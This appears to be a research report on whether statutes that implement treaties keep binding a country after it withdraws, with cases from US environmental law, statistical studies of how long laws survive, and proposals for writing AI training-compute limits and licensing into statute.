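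Congress can override the presumption by telling an agency when it must act, as it did in a labour law under which the Labor Secretary "shall" sue over a union election after finding probable cause of a violation. The Court also left open what would happen if an agency refused to act because it wrongly thought it had no power, or adopted a policy so extreme that it amounted to abandoning its duties. The bribery pause might have come close to such a policy had it been permanent and had the attorney general not been able to make exceptions. It is also hard to say who could have sued, because private parties generally have no standing to demand that the government prosecute someone else. In 2023 the Court held that two states could not sue to demand more immigration arrests.

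The challengers in the bird case avoided *Heckler* because they challenged a written opinion about what the law means. They did not ask Caproni to order any prosecution, and her ruling did not require one. If the department had stopped bringing cases over waste pits without explanation, they would probably have had nothing to challenge. An executive that wants to ignore a statute therefore has a reason to do it quietly, but it also has a reason to put the policy in writing, because companies won't spend less on compliance unless they are fairly confident they won't be prosecuted.

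### The Clean Air Act after the climate exits

The modern Clean Air Act dates from 1970, more than twenty years before the UN climate convention, so Congress did not pass it to carry out a climate treaty. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026), Congress has funded climate research since the late 1970s but has never directed agencies to limit greenhouse gases. Presidents who wanted to meet American climate pledges used the Clean Air Act because they had no climate statute.

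The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set standards for any pollutant from new vehicles that, in the administrator's "judgment", helps cause air pollution that endangers public health or welfare. In 2003 the agency declined to regulate greenhouse gases. The Supreme Court ruled against it by five votes to four in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), holding that these gases are air pollutants under the Act. The Court also distinguished a refusal to make rules, which judges can review, from a refusal to enforce them. The EPA made its endangerment finding for greenhouse gases in 2009, then set standards for cars in 2010 and for trucks in 2011.

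The finding stayed in place after the United States first left the Paris Agreement in November 2020, although the first Trump administration had loosened the car standards. The second exit took effect on 27 January 2026, three weeks after the administration announced that it was also leaving the UN climate convention. On 18 February, EPA published its repeal of the finding and of every greenhouse-gas standard for vehicles. Withdrawal from the UN convention takes a year from formal notice, as Nevitt and Patel note, so the United States was still a party when EPA published the repeal.

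Leaving the treaties did not give EPA a legal reason for the repeal. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program lists the reasons it gave:

- The Act covers only pollutants with direct local or regional effects.
- Emissions from new American vehicles are too small to endanger anyone.
- Regulating them is costly and futile.

The second of these reverses EPA's earlier view. In 2009 the agency calculated that American vehicles had produced about 4% of the world's greenhouse gases in 2005, more than any country except China, the United States, Russia and India.

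Lawyers disagree about how much the repeal weakens other rules. Skadden's *The Future of Climate Change Regulation and Litigation* (2026) describes the repeal as a threat to the legal basis for rules on power plants and on methane from oil and gas. The Congressional Research Service thinks that only the vehicle rules depended directly on the finding and that the others cited it as scientific support. The difference may not matter much in practice, because EPA has started withdrawing the other rules too.

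Seventeen health and environmental groups and eighteen young people sued on the day EPA published the repeal. Twenty-four states and a number of cities and counties joined them in March, while West Virginia, Kentucky and 23 other states asked to defend the repeal. The Climate Litigation Database's *American Public Health Association v. EPA* (2026) records that on 5 October the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the repeal while it considers the case. The court also refused to wait for EPA to reconsider, and gave the parties 30 days to propose a format for their written arguments. It had not yet ruled whether the repeal is lawful, so carmakers have had no federal greenhouse-gas standards to meet in the meantime.

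Two Harvard experts call the repeal "largely unwanted by industry" in *The legal reasoning behind the endangerment rescission* (Jenks and Dewey, 2026). But the carmakers' main trade group filed a brief in June 2026 opposing the young people's request to suspend the repeal. A trade association for electric vehicles did sue EPA, and its members have more to lose because they sell the vehicles the standards encouraged people to buy.

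If EPA wins on its first argument, that the Act gives it no authority, domestic regulation may be harder to restore than treaty membership. The Harvard programme warns that later administrations could then not regulate greenhouse gases under the Act at all. A future president would need a new statute from Congress. Nevitt and Patel think a president could rejoin both the UN convention and the Paris Agreement within 120 days of taking office, relying on the Senate's consent from 1992.

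### A phase-down written in numbers

Hydrofluorocarbons, or HFCs, are gases used mainly in refrigerators and air conditioners. Some warm the climate thousands of times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. In 2016 the parties to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, agreed in the Kigali Amendment to reduce HFCs.

President Trump signed the American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act on December 27, 2020. The United States did not ratify the Kigali Amendment until October 2022, according to an EPA release on Refindustry. The Act covers the same gases as the amendment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Hydrofluorocarbon Phasedown*, but it lists them itself and sets its own schedule, so its limits do not depend on whether the United States is a party to the amendment.

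The first cut, of 10%, applied from 2022. EPA (2024) gives the later limits on consumption (production plus imports, minus exports), weighted by how much each gas warms the climate:

| Years | Share of baseline | Cap, in million tonnes of CO2 equivalent a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2024–2028 | 60% | 181.5 |
| 2029–2033 | 30% | 90.8 |
| 2034–2035 | 20% | 60.5 |
| 2036 onwards | 15% | 45.4 |

Companies need allowances to make or import HFCs. By 1 October each year, EPA issues allowances for the following year, and the total may not exceed the cap (EPA, 2023). If EPA issued none, nobody could lawfully make or import HFCs, and the companies that depend on them would be the first to complain. Failing to enforce the bird law, by contrast, would save oil companies money.

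The AIM Act limits how many allowances one agency may issue, so a judge could compare that limit with the number issued. This design also avoids the problem that defeated Canada's Kyoto Act, whose national emissions target was too broad for judges to enforce.

The caps have held so far under an administration that has repealed or weakened most other federal climate rules. EPA has kept issuing allowances, including 2026 allowances for the gas in asthma inhalers. When it relaxed other refrigerant rules in May 2026, EPA said its duties under the Act "must be met unless and until Congress amends federal law".

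EPA relaxed rules made under another part of the same Act, which authorises the agency to restrict HFCs in particular products but does not specify how strictly. Beveridge & Diamond's *EPA Finalizes Targeted Relief from HFC Technology Transitions Rule* describes later deadlines and looser interim limits, which followed petitions and lawsuits by several industry groups. Resnick's trade column *EPA Delays HFC Refrigeration Deadlines, Scraps R-410A Installation Cutoff* puts the delays at two to six years for most kinds of refrigeration and cites EPA's estimate that they will add 68.1 million tonnes of emissions by 2050. That is a little over a third of what the cap allows companies to consume in 2026 alone. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, challenged the change in court in July (NRDC, *Petition for Review*, 2026).

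One statute therefore gave the same officials both a duty and a power, and they carried out the duty while loosening the discretionary rules. This is about as clear a comparison as the American record offers, though the duty also had wealthier supporters. American chemical companies make the replacement gases and supported the Act, which limits the older, cheaper gases that compete with them. Supermarkets have to buy the new equipment, and EPA expected its looser product rules to save them more than $800 million. The caps might have come under more pressure if chemical companies had borne the cost.

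Congress also protected those companies against countries that refuse to join in. From 2033 the Act bans HFC exports to any country without similar limits. The ban needs no treaty, and it addresses part of the complaint that complying alone puts a country at a disadvantage.

A harder test of lock-in will come on 1 January 2029, when the cap falls by half. Until then, the evidence is good but limited, because the president who could have attacked the schedule had signed it himself.

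### Suits by citizens and states

A statute is harder to ignore if people outside the executive can enforce it. In September 2026 the Fish and Wildlife Service applied its narrow reading of the bird law to the Endangered Species Act, telling staff that killing a protected animal is illegal only if someone targets it. In *Trump administration allows inadvertent killing of endangered species* (Brown, 2026), experts say that a timber company could now log a forest knowing that rare birds would die. But the Endangered Species Act, unlike the bird law, lets private groups sue the company. The judge would not have to accept the agency's reading, because the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies on unclear statutes in 2024.

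The Clean Air Act allows private suits too, and the Justice Department has tried to stop one. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued the AI company xAI over air pollution from gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, that power a data centre in nearby Memphis, Tennessee. On 15 June 2026 the department asked to join the case and have it dismissed (Mitchell Williams, *Citizen Suit Enforcement/Clean Air Act*, 2026). It argued that the Act lets the government end such suits and that the Constitution leaves enforcement decisions to the executive (Greenberg Traurig, *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits*).

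The judge let the government join on 19 October but refused to dismiss the case. According to a summary by Chagnon, Flynn and colleagues in *Bulletin of Developments in Environmental and Administrative Law*, she found that the Act entitles the government to take part in the case but not to remove the plaintiffs from it. She rejected xAI's own request for dismissal on 30 October, according to Earthjustice, an environmental law group.

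Citizens can enforce only existing rules, so these suits cannot bring back the vehicle standards that EPA repealed. States can do somewhat more, because they can pass their own laws where federal law allows it. Skadden thinks the repeal may encourage them to regulate, and may help people who sue large polluters for damages. But Congress can also block state rules. The AIM Act barred new state rules on some uses of HFCs for at least five years, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Regulatory Tracker*. Manufacturers got one national market in return for the phase-down, but states lost some of their ability to respond with their own rules if EPA relaxed its product rules.

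The Mississippi ruling does not bind other courts, and the Justice Department's constitutional argument would apply well beyond air pollution law. If the Supreme Court accepted that argument, a president who did not want to enforce a statute could also stop private groups from enforcing it, and Congress could not prevent this by drafting the right to sue more clearly.

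## What statistical studies say about the survival and effect of such laws

Statistical studies give some reason to expect implementing statutes to last and to affect conduct, but no published study seems to have compared compliance after withdrawal with and without such a statute. The closest research examines how long laws last, whether domestic laws change what governments do, and why countries leave international organisations. It covers far more laws than the cases above, most of which are well known because they were disputed, whereas a statute that keeps working after withdrawal rarely leads to a lawsuit.

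### How long laws last

Researchers who study how long laws last often estimate a hazard rate, the chance that a law still in force will end within the next year. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *How long do policy changes matter*, found that just under 80% of American state policies that narrowly won a referendum were in place a century later. If the risk were the same every year, a hazard rate of about 0.22% would produce that result.

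A state might have adopted a policy later even if the first vote had failed, so Freitas-Groff isolated the effect of the vote by comparing narrow wins with narrow losses. The comparison covered more than 800 state policies since 1900 whose vote came within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold. A proposal that won 50.5% of the vote is probably much like one that won 49.5%, so a lasting difference between the two groups should come from the result itself. Just under 40% of the narrow losers were in place after a hundred years, so winning raised the chance by about 40 percentage points. The gap shrank mostly in the first few decades, as later attempts to pass some of the losing proposals succeeded.

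Freitas-Groff argues that policies last because people stop paying attention to them after the vote. Consistent with this, policies lasted less well if they affected more people or had received more newspaper coverage before the election. The data contain no evidence that policies build their own support over time, which counts against the theory that laws last because companies and interest groups organise around them. If Freitas-Groff is right, withdrawing from a treaty puts the implementing statute at risk, because it brings an old subject back into the news.

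The main weakness of this evidence is that voters in a referendum can only say yes or no, while legislators can bargain. In smaller samples of taxes and congressional legislation, Freitas-Groff found that failed proposals often passed later in a weaker form, so the first vote may have mattered less. A flat ban on a weapon is fairly close to a yes-or-no question, but export controls are much easier to adjust by degrees, so the referendum results probably apply less to them.

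Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, studied how long significant laws last before a later Congress amends them. Congress was more likely to amend a law that had passed under divided government or when the House and Senate were far apart politically. Maltzman and Shipan argue that a strong, united coalition can write the law it wants and protect it, while a mixed coalition produces a less durable bargain. But an amendment can strengthen a law as well as weaken it, so early amendment is a poor measure of failure.

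This seems to conflict with the veto-player model, in which disagreement protects a law. The two fit together better if the effect of disagreement depends on when it occurs. Disagreement while Congress writes a law may leave a bargain that somebody wants to reopen, but later disagreement makes repeal harder. LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* (2015) describes research by political scientists Jordan Ragusa and Nate Birkhead, who used old newspapers and reference books to list major repeals from 1877 to 2012 and found that repeal was less likely when the House and Senate were further apart.

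Ragusa and Birkhead found that party politics mattered most. Repeal was most likely when the majority party was united and had just returned to power after a long time in the minority, as the Republicans had in 1995. Their model predicts that a one-standard-deviation increase in the majority's unity in that Congress raised the probability of repeal by 208%, so a law with a 1% risk of repeal would have had a risk of about 3.1%.

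They also found that Congress often repeals wartime laws soon after the war ends. An implementing statute similarly loses its original purpose after treaty withdrawal, so this finding is probably the best statistical hint that such statutes face a higher risk of repeal than ordinary laws. It is only a weak hint, because the dataset consists of famous and bitterly contested repeals, while most implementing statutes are obscure and Congress could repeal one without press coverage.

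A law can also lose its funding while its text survives. In *After Enactment*, Berry, Burden and Howell (2010) tracked spending on the federal domestic programmes that Congress created between 1971 and 2003. Programmes were more likely to end when the party balance in Congress had shifted since their creation. This finding is more relevant to inspectors and licensing offices than to a criminal ban, which needs almost no funding to stay in force.

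Maltzman argues in a project summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, that companies will not invest in complying with a law they expect Congress to rescind or revise. A treaty withdrawal that makes repeal look likely could therefore reduce compliance even if Congress never votes on repeal.

### The selection problem

Governments that already intend to comply with a treaty are more likely to pass a law to implement it. Researchers call this a selection problem, because if countries with such laws comply better, the cause may be the law or the government's existing intention to comply.

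In this invented example, a hundred countries leave a weapons treaty, and sixty of them have an implementing statute. The table shows how many continue to comply.

| Government after the exit | With a statute | Without a statute |
|---|---|---|
| Still wants the limits | 45 of 50 | 9 of 10 |
| No longer wants them | 3 of 10 | 9 of 30 |
| All countries | 48 of 60 (80%) | 18 of 40 (45%) |

In this table, statutes have no effect on compliance. Willing governments comply 90% of the time and unwilling ones 30% of the time, whether or not they have a statute. The overall compliance rate in the bottom row is 35 percentage points higher for countries with statutes only because more of their governments are willing.

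A simple comparison can also make these statutes look less useful than they are. Canada's opposition parties passed the Kyoto Act because they did not trust the government to comply. If legislatures often pass statutes for that reason, the statutes will be concentrated in countries whose governments are reluctant to comply.

According to *Experimentally Testing the Effectiveness of Human Rights Treaties*, scholars still disagree about whether the main human rights agreements have changed governments' behaviour at all, partly because causation is hard to show. Some have turned to experiments, which can test how people respond to a treaty commitment, but researchers cannot randomly assign implementing statutes to countries.

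### Climate laws and emissions

*Reduction in greenhouse gas emissions from national climate legislation* (Eskander and Fankhauser, 2020) covers 133 countries from 1999 to 2016. It estimates that each new climate law cut a country's annual carbon dioxide emissions per unit of GDP by 0.78% during the law's first three years and by 1.79% after that. If those effects compound, a country with ten laws more than three years old would emit about a sixth less for the same economic output than without them. The paper estimates that climate laws reduced global carbon dioxide emissions by 5.9 billion tonnes in 2016, more than the United States emitted that year. The effect on other greenhouse gases was much smaller.

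The result came mainly from acts of parliament and from countries with a strong rule of law. This gives some support for putting limits into statute, but governments may choose statutes for the policies they most want to keep, much as Nyarko suggests presidents do with treaties. In that case, the governments' commitment would explain the cuts, rather than the form of the law.

Eskander and Fankhauser checked their estimates by splitting the sample and measuring emissions in different ways. Such checks can show that a result does not depend on one group of countries or one measure, but they cannot rule out that a country passes climate laws in the same years that it turns against coal for other reasons. The estimate is also an average over very different laws, and a parliamentary act can achieve close to nothing, as the Kyoto Act did.

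### Atrocity laws that earlier governments left behind

One way around the selection problem is to study laws that a government inherited. Berlin and Dancy (2017), in *The Difference Law Makes*, did this for national laws against genocide and crimes against humanity. They looked at 100 countries that moved towards democracy, or gained independence from an autocratic state, between 1970 and 2010. They mainly examined whether countries that had an atrocity law before the change later put more officials of the old regime on trial.

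Many of those laws came from repressive governments with no plan to use them. Guatemala added genocide to its criminal code in 1973 as part of a general overhaul, and prosecutors later used that code against a former head of state, Efraín Ríos Montt. Such rulers had little reason to make their own prosecution easier, so a wish to hold trials probably does not explain why they passed the laws. Berlin and Dancy separately counted laws passed after the transition, because a new government may pass one in order to prosecute.

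The data cover 2,103 country-years, each of which is one country observed for one year. Courts opened 548 new trials and reached 358 verdicts. New trials began in 267 of the country-years, or about one in eight. In countries where an atrocity law predated the transition, courts started trials sooner, held more of them and reached more verdicts.

Berlin and Dancy think an existing law helps because it removes legal obstacles that stop other prosecutions:

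- A country without an atrocity law can pass one and apply it to past crimes, but judges may refuse to punish people under a law that did not exist at the time. Uruguay passed such a law in 2011, and its Supreme Court struck it down in 2013.
- Prosecutors can charge officials with ordinary murder instead, but the time limit may have run out. Bulgaria's Supreme Court blocked cases about communist-era killings for this reason.
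- An amnesty may cover ordinary crimes but not international ones. Guatemala's 1996 amnesty excluded genocide and crimes against humanity, so the charges under the 1973 code could go ahead.

This is the most persuasive of the studies on conduct because it explains where the laws came from and how they work. One weakness is that a dictatorship that modernises its criminal code may also have better-trained judges and prosecutors, who could account for some of the later trials. Berlin and Dancy acknowledge that their result conflicts with earlier studies that found formal legal provisions did little to protect human rights.

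The result is less helpful to the case for lock-in than it first appears, because the trials followed a change of regime, when at least some influential people wanted them. An inherited law made prosecution easier for those people, as section 17 did for the Philippine government that surrendered Duterte. The study's main comparison does not cover what the same laws achieved while the governments that passed them were still in power.

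Lupu (2015), in *Legislative Veto Players and the Effects of International Human Rights Agreements*, deals more directly with unwilling governments. A leader who wants to repress opponents by legal means, such as a new law against protest, may need the legislature's consent. Legislators who can refuse consent make legal repression harder, and Lupu argues that this can help make a human rights treaty credible. The leader can still use illegal means, such as secret detention, but risks severe penalties. The same reasoning would apply to a domestic weapons ban after treaty withdrawal. A president who opposed the ban would be less likely to pursue repeal and more likely to break the law or not enforce it.

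### How often and why countries leave

Withdrawals from international organisations are less common than the news suggests. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) records 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year across all countries and organisations, with no upward trend. By some calculations, governments carry out only about 10% of their threats to leave. In 2018, for example, President Trump threatened to leave the Universal Postal Union, won lower costs for the United States and then stayed.

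Countries are more likely to leave an international organisation when their preferences have diverged from those of other members and when their power is declining. Populist and nationalist governments are not systematically more likely to leave, and organisations with tough enforcement do not lose more members. von Borzyskowski and Vabulas conclude that leaving is usually a last attempt to bargain for changes, which can concern anything from policy to budget contributions. A withdrawal over budget contributions is therefore a poor test of lock-in.

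About half of the countries that leave come back. The United States left UNESCO, the UN's cultural organisation, at the end of 1984 and returned in 2003, then left again in 2018 and returned in 2023. When a country does return, a statute only has to survive until then. Even at the raised repeal risk of 3.1% a year in the example above, a law would have about an 85% chance of surviving five years and a 53% chance of surviving twenty.

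These figures cover organisations with at least three member states, a secretariat and regular meetings, so they leave out two-country missile treaties and informal deals such as the one with Iran. They come mainly from news reports, which may miss exits from small organisations. They record only membership, not what a country did after leaving.

### The comparison nobody has made

A study of compliance after withdrawal could start from those 387 cases and from the *ExitUS Dataset*, which lists more than 160 times since 1945 that the United States withdrew support from an international agreement or organisation. Many of the cases would drop out, because leaving a body like the International Lead and Zinc Study Group doesn't end any rule that a company has to follow at home. For each remaining exit, researchers would need to record:

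- whether an implementing statute existed, when it passed, and whether it contained a self-terminating clause
- which parts of the statute were duties and which were powers
- why the government left, and whether it had objected to the required conduct or only to the cost or the inspections
- who controlled the legislature, and whether anyone outside the executive could sue
- what the country did for several years before and after the exit, measured in the same way throughout

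The last item would be the hardest to get because leaving a weapons treaty usually ends the inspections and declarations that show whether a country is complying. Climate, trade and atrocity laws are better subjects for study because emissions, trade and criminal trials leave records whether or not a country belongs to a treaty.

The number of usable exits also limits what studies can detect. By the usual statistical standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), a study would need about 27 exits with a statute and 27 without to detect the 35-point gap in the invented example. To detect a rise in compliance from 65% to 80%, it would need about 136 of each, and there may not have been that many.

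Comparing duties and powers within a single statute would partly avoid the selection problem, because the same government, with the same wishes, faces both. The American law on refrigerant gases allows that comparison, although the United States has not left the ozone treaty. Researchers would need a few dozen similar statutes from countries that did leave, and would need to check that the duties were not just the parts that industry already supported.

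## How AI compute and licensing rules could be written into statute

No treaty limits the computing power used to train AI models, so no country has withdrawn from one. As of December 2026, developers have made voluntary promises and are subject to a few ordinary statutes, most of which require them to disclose information. A legislature that wanted stricter limits to outlast a treaty would need a new kind of act. The earlier cases offer plenty of guidance on how to word one, but even a well-worded act could fail if better algorithms let developers train dangerous models with too little computation to fall under it.

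### Promises and statutes in December 2026

The US government has lately argued against any such treaty. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, its delegation promoted "the rejection of global governance for the pursuit of real AI sovereignty", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). MeriTalk reported that the summit's declaration stressed voluntary, industry-led measures. A treaty would also need China to join, and Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) suggests the two governments were moving apart.

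On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord. The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is not legally binding (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), but the White House was reportedly considering giving it legal force (Open Magazine, 2026, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*).

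The federal government also reviews advanced models under an executive order of 2 June 2026 and a voluntary framework. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to publish that framework.

In the United States, the legally binding AI rules come from the states. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a company that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations must report serious safety incidents within 15 days. If its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, it must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The law does not forbid any training run or require a licence. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws.

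The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations. The model's developer must then assess and reduce the risks.

| Commitment | What it requires | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Federal model reviews, June 2026 | Nothing compulsory | The president, or a company that declines to take part |
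| White House Accord, September 2026 | Nothing compulsory | The president, or any company that signed |
| California, SB 53 | Risk plans and incident reports | The state legislature and governor, or Congress |
| New York, RAISE Act | Risk plans and incident reports, from January 2027 | The state legislature and governor, or Congress |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar duties, with yearly independent audits from 2028 | The state legislature and governor, or Congress |
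| EU AI Act | Risk assessment and reduction for the largest models | The European Parliament and national governments, on a proposal from the European Commission |

### How secure the state and European laws are

A president cannot repeal a state law. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but the laws stay in force unless a judge or a legislature removes them. Congress can override them, because federal law prevails over state law, a principle called pre-emption. A White House framework proposes pre-empting state AI laws, but AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, described it in July as not yet enacted.

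A federal law pre-empting state AI laws would normally need sixty votes in the Senate, so the filibuster protects those laws. In July 2025, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove a freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill.

A less obvious weakness of California's law is that it does not apply where it "strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract" between a developer and a federal body. The president's officials write those contracts, so they could excuse a developer from part of the law without asking Congress, though only where the conflict is strict.

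Only California's attorney general may sue for the law's penalties, which cannot exceed $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company with revenue in the billions. However, Californians elect their attorney general separately from the governor, so neither the governor nor the president can order the office to stop bringing cases.

The EU's AI Act is probably the hardest of these laws to repeal. The Commission would have to propose the repeal, and a majority of the European Parliament would have to agree, as would at least 15 of the 27 member governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. No government can leave the Act without leaving the EU. The Act can still be revised, though, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying its rules for high-risk systems, which had not yet taken effect.

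None of these statutes limits computing power, so none would keep a country within such a limit after it withdrew from a treaty. They do show that legislatures can define AI models by the amount of computation used to train them, as a treaty probably would.

### The MIRI draft treaty

The most detailed proposal for a treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects superintelligent AI built with present methods to cause catastrophe. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted fifteen articles for a coalition led by the United States and China. The main limits apply to single training runs:

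| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Advance report, approved methods only, and written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10^24 operations | Banned |
| More than 10^23 operations of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Banned |

These limits are far stricter than anything in force. According to Scher and colleagues, between 50 and 100 existing models had already been trained with more than 10^24 operations by mid-2025. People could keep using those models, but nobody could train a new one on that scale without an exemption.

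The draft controls chips to enforce the limits. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* compares a cluster of that size to a well-funded university lab's. Each country would have 120 days to find its clusters and hand over a register of them, which it would then update at least every 90 days.

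The figure of 16 follows from the training limits. An H100 running at half its top speed, with the low-precision arithmetic common in AI, performs about 10^15 operations a second. An unregistered cluster of 16 would therefore need 7.3 days to reach the reporting threshold of 10^22 operations and two years to reach the ban at 10^24.

Leaving the coalition would be much harder than leaving the Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires 90 days' notice. A country would have to give twelve months' notice and cite extraordinary events that threaten its supreme interests. During that year, it would have to ship its large clusters and chipmaking machines to places the coalition approves, or permanently disable them. Afterward, the remaining members could still use sanctions, and as a last resort sabotage or military force, if they had credible evidence that the country was trying to build superintelligence.

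Scher and colleagues cite the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 and the changes Congress made to the Clean Air Act after the Montreal Protocol as precedents for restricting private companies. The comparison with the 1998 Act is partly fair, since Congress did pass a criminal ban to carry out an arms treaty. But the draft relies heavily on inspections, the part of the Act that would stop working if the United States withdrew from the Convention, so an AI statute that copied the Act closely would have the same weakness.

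Scher and colleagues accept that governments currently lack the political will for such an agreement. They describe a slower route that starts with hotlines and joint declarations.

### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager, Ben Harack and colleagues, proposes a new international organisation that would check whether each country regulates its AI developers to an agreed standard. The organisation would certify countries that meet the standard, and each country would license its own companies. Certified countries would pass laws against importing goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. The organisation's design would draw on the bodies that set international standards for aviation, shipping and preventing money laundering.

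This spreads enforcement across many statutes. If the United States left the treaty, its own licensing law might lapse or weaken, but a French or Japanese import ban would stay in force and now apply to American products. American companies would have a commercial reason to oppose withdrawal, as American chemical companies do under the chemical weapons treaty.

The MIRI draft would also cut outsiders off from chips, but it depends mainly on limits that one government has to impose on its own developers. The certification design is less vulnerable to a single hostile president, but it relies on importing countries to enforce the ban. Many of them depend on American AI services, and a government might well grant an exception if it couldn't enforce the ban and keep its banks and hospitals running. The threat of a ban would work better against a small country than against the country that supplies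 most of the products.

An American statute of this kind also needs careful wording. If it banned imports from any country "not certified under the agreement", the ban could continue after the United States withdrew, because the organisation would still be certifying other countries. The United States would then be enforcing the decisions of a body in which it no longer had a vote. That would be legal but probably unpopular.

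### A model act

Suppose that the United States joined a treaty like the MIRI draft and Congress wanted the limits to survive a later withdrawal. This invented act uses the draft's numbers:

| Clause | Wording | Likely effect of withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | "No person or federal agency may carry out a training run of more than 10^24 operations." | Continues |
| Licence | "The Secretary shall refuse a licence for a run of more than 10^22 operations unless a federal inspector certifies that it meets the tests in this Act." | Continues, if officials apply the tests honestly |
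| Chip registry | "The owner of a cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents shall register it, so that officials can enforce this Act." | Continues |
| Inspections | "No licensed run may proceed without a federal inspector on site. Foreign inspectors may attend while the treaty is in force." | Federal inspections continue, foreign ones end |
| Funding | "The Secretary shall charge licence fees and spend them on inspections." | Continues, if officials collect and spend the money |
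| Private suits | "Any state, or any person whom a violation injures, may sue to stop it." | Continues, though the Justice Department may dispute it |
| Withdrawal | "This Act applies whether or not the United States is a party to any treaty." | Holds until Congress changes it |

### The ban and the licence

The ban should survive because, like the criminal ban on chemical weapons, it forbids conduct directly and supplies its own definition. Congress would have to write the training limit into the act instead of referring to the treaty's limit. Under the draft treaty, a technical body can change the training limits unless the United States or China vetoes the change, and in an emergency its director-general alone can change them for thirty days. An act that banned any run "above the limit in force under the treaty" would follow each change automatically, as Britain's 1972 Act did with European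 law, but after withdrawal it would have no limit to refer to.

A statute that relies on a treaty's members to set the number later might fail even while the country belongs to the treaty. In 2006 the federal appeals court in Washington refused to treat later decisions by the Montreal Protocol's members as binding American law, partly because it doubted that Congress could hand lawmaking to an international body. Writing the number into the act avoids both this problem and the one that withdrawal would create.

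The model ban also names federal agencies, which the 1998 Act does not clearly do. The gap matters more here because an army may badly want a better AI model but has little use for old nerve agents.

Congress could pass the ban under its power over commerce, because developers buy chips and electricity and sell their products across state lines. It would not need the treaty to give it that power, so the question in *Missouri v. Holland* should not arise.

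The draft treaty's limits on research are much less secure. They would stop scientists from publishing or teaching some methods for making AI more capable, and a treaty cannot override the Constitution's protection of speech. In the closest case, the government sued in 1979 to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an account of how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case as moot, so the courts never settled the question. While a treaty was in force, the government could at least argue that scientists in China faced the same limits. It would lose that argument on withdrawal, so a court would probably strike down the research limits before any other part of such an act.

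Under the licence clause, nobody could lawfully start a training run above 10^22 operations unless officials issued a licence, so official inaction would hold back developers without weakening the limit. The caps on refrigerant gases work the same way. An administration that wanted more training would have to issue licences and give written reasons, which a court could review.

It could still approve every application. The act therefore needs tests that an outsider could check, such as whether the developer used only listed methods. "Consistent with national security" would be a poor test, because almost any official could say that a run met it.

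Copying the treaty's requirement for two inspectors' signatures into the statute would be a mistake. After withdrawal, no Chinese inspector would come, so the Secretary could not lawfully license anything above 10^22 operations. A treaty-linked condition in the 1998 Act ends inspections, but this one would shut down an industry. Supporters of the treaty might welcome that for a few weeks, but a court could rule that the condition had lapsed, and Congress would face heavy pressure to amend the whole act.

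### The registry and the inspectors

The 1998 Act limits company reports to what the international inspectors need, so the duty to report probably lapses when they leave. The model registry has a stated domestic purpose, which should be enough to keep it in force. Owners may also object to it less over time, since most of the cost comes in the first few months.

There are precedents for domestic inspectors outside arms control. Scher and colleagues note that American meat plants may not slaughter animals unless a federal inspector is on site, and that every commercial nuclear power plant has two resident inspectors. The meat rule is the more useful model for a lasting law because if a president cut the number of inspectors, plants would have to stop work and their owners would complain to Congress within days. Under the model act, a developer waiting to start an expensive run would have the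 same reason to lobby for the inspectors' budget.

That protects the inspectors' jobs better than their independence. A developer wants an inspector on site to sign the form, but would be happy with one who signed it without checking anything.

### Money, lawsuits and pardons

Yearly budgets are a weak point of most regulatory statutes, so the model act funds inspections through fees. Fees don't need a yearly vote in Congress, but the agency's own leaders can still decline the money. In 2024 the Supreme Court upheld the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's standing funding, which comes from the Federal Reserve without a yearly vote. Early in 2025 the bureau's acting director, chosen by the president, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau would not take its next payment. The model act therefore provides that the Secretary "shall" charge and spend the fees, although someone may still have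 to sue to enforce this.

Few people could use the right to sue, because a plaintiff would need standing and it is hard to say whom a secret training run injures before anything goes wrong. A rival developer that had obeyed the ban might have standing, because the violation put it at a disadvantage. States might also have standing in some cases.

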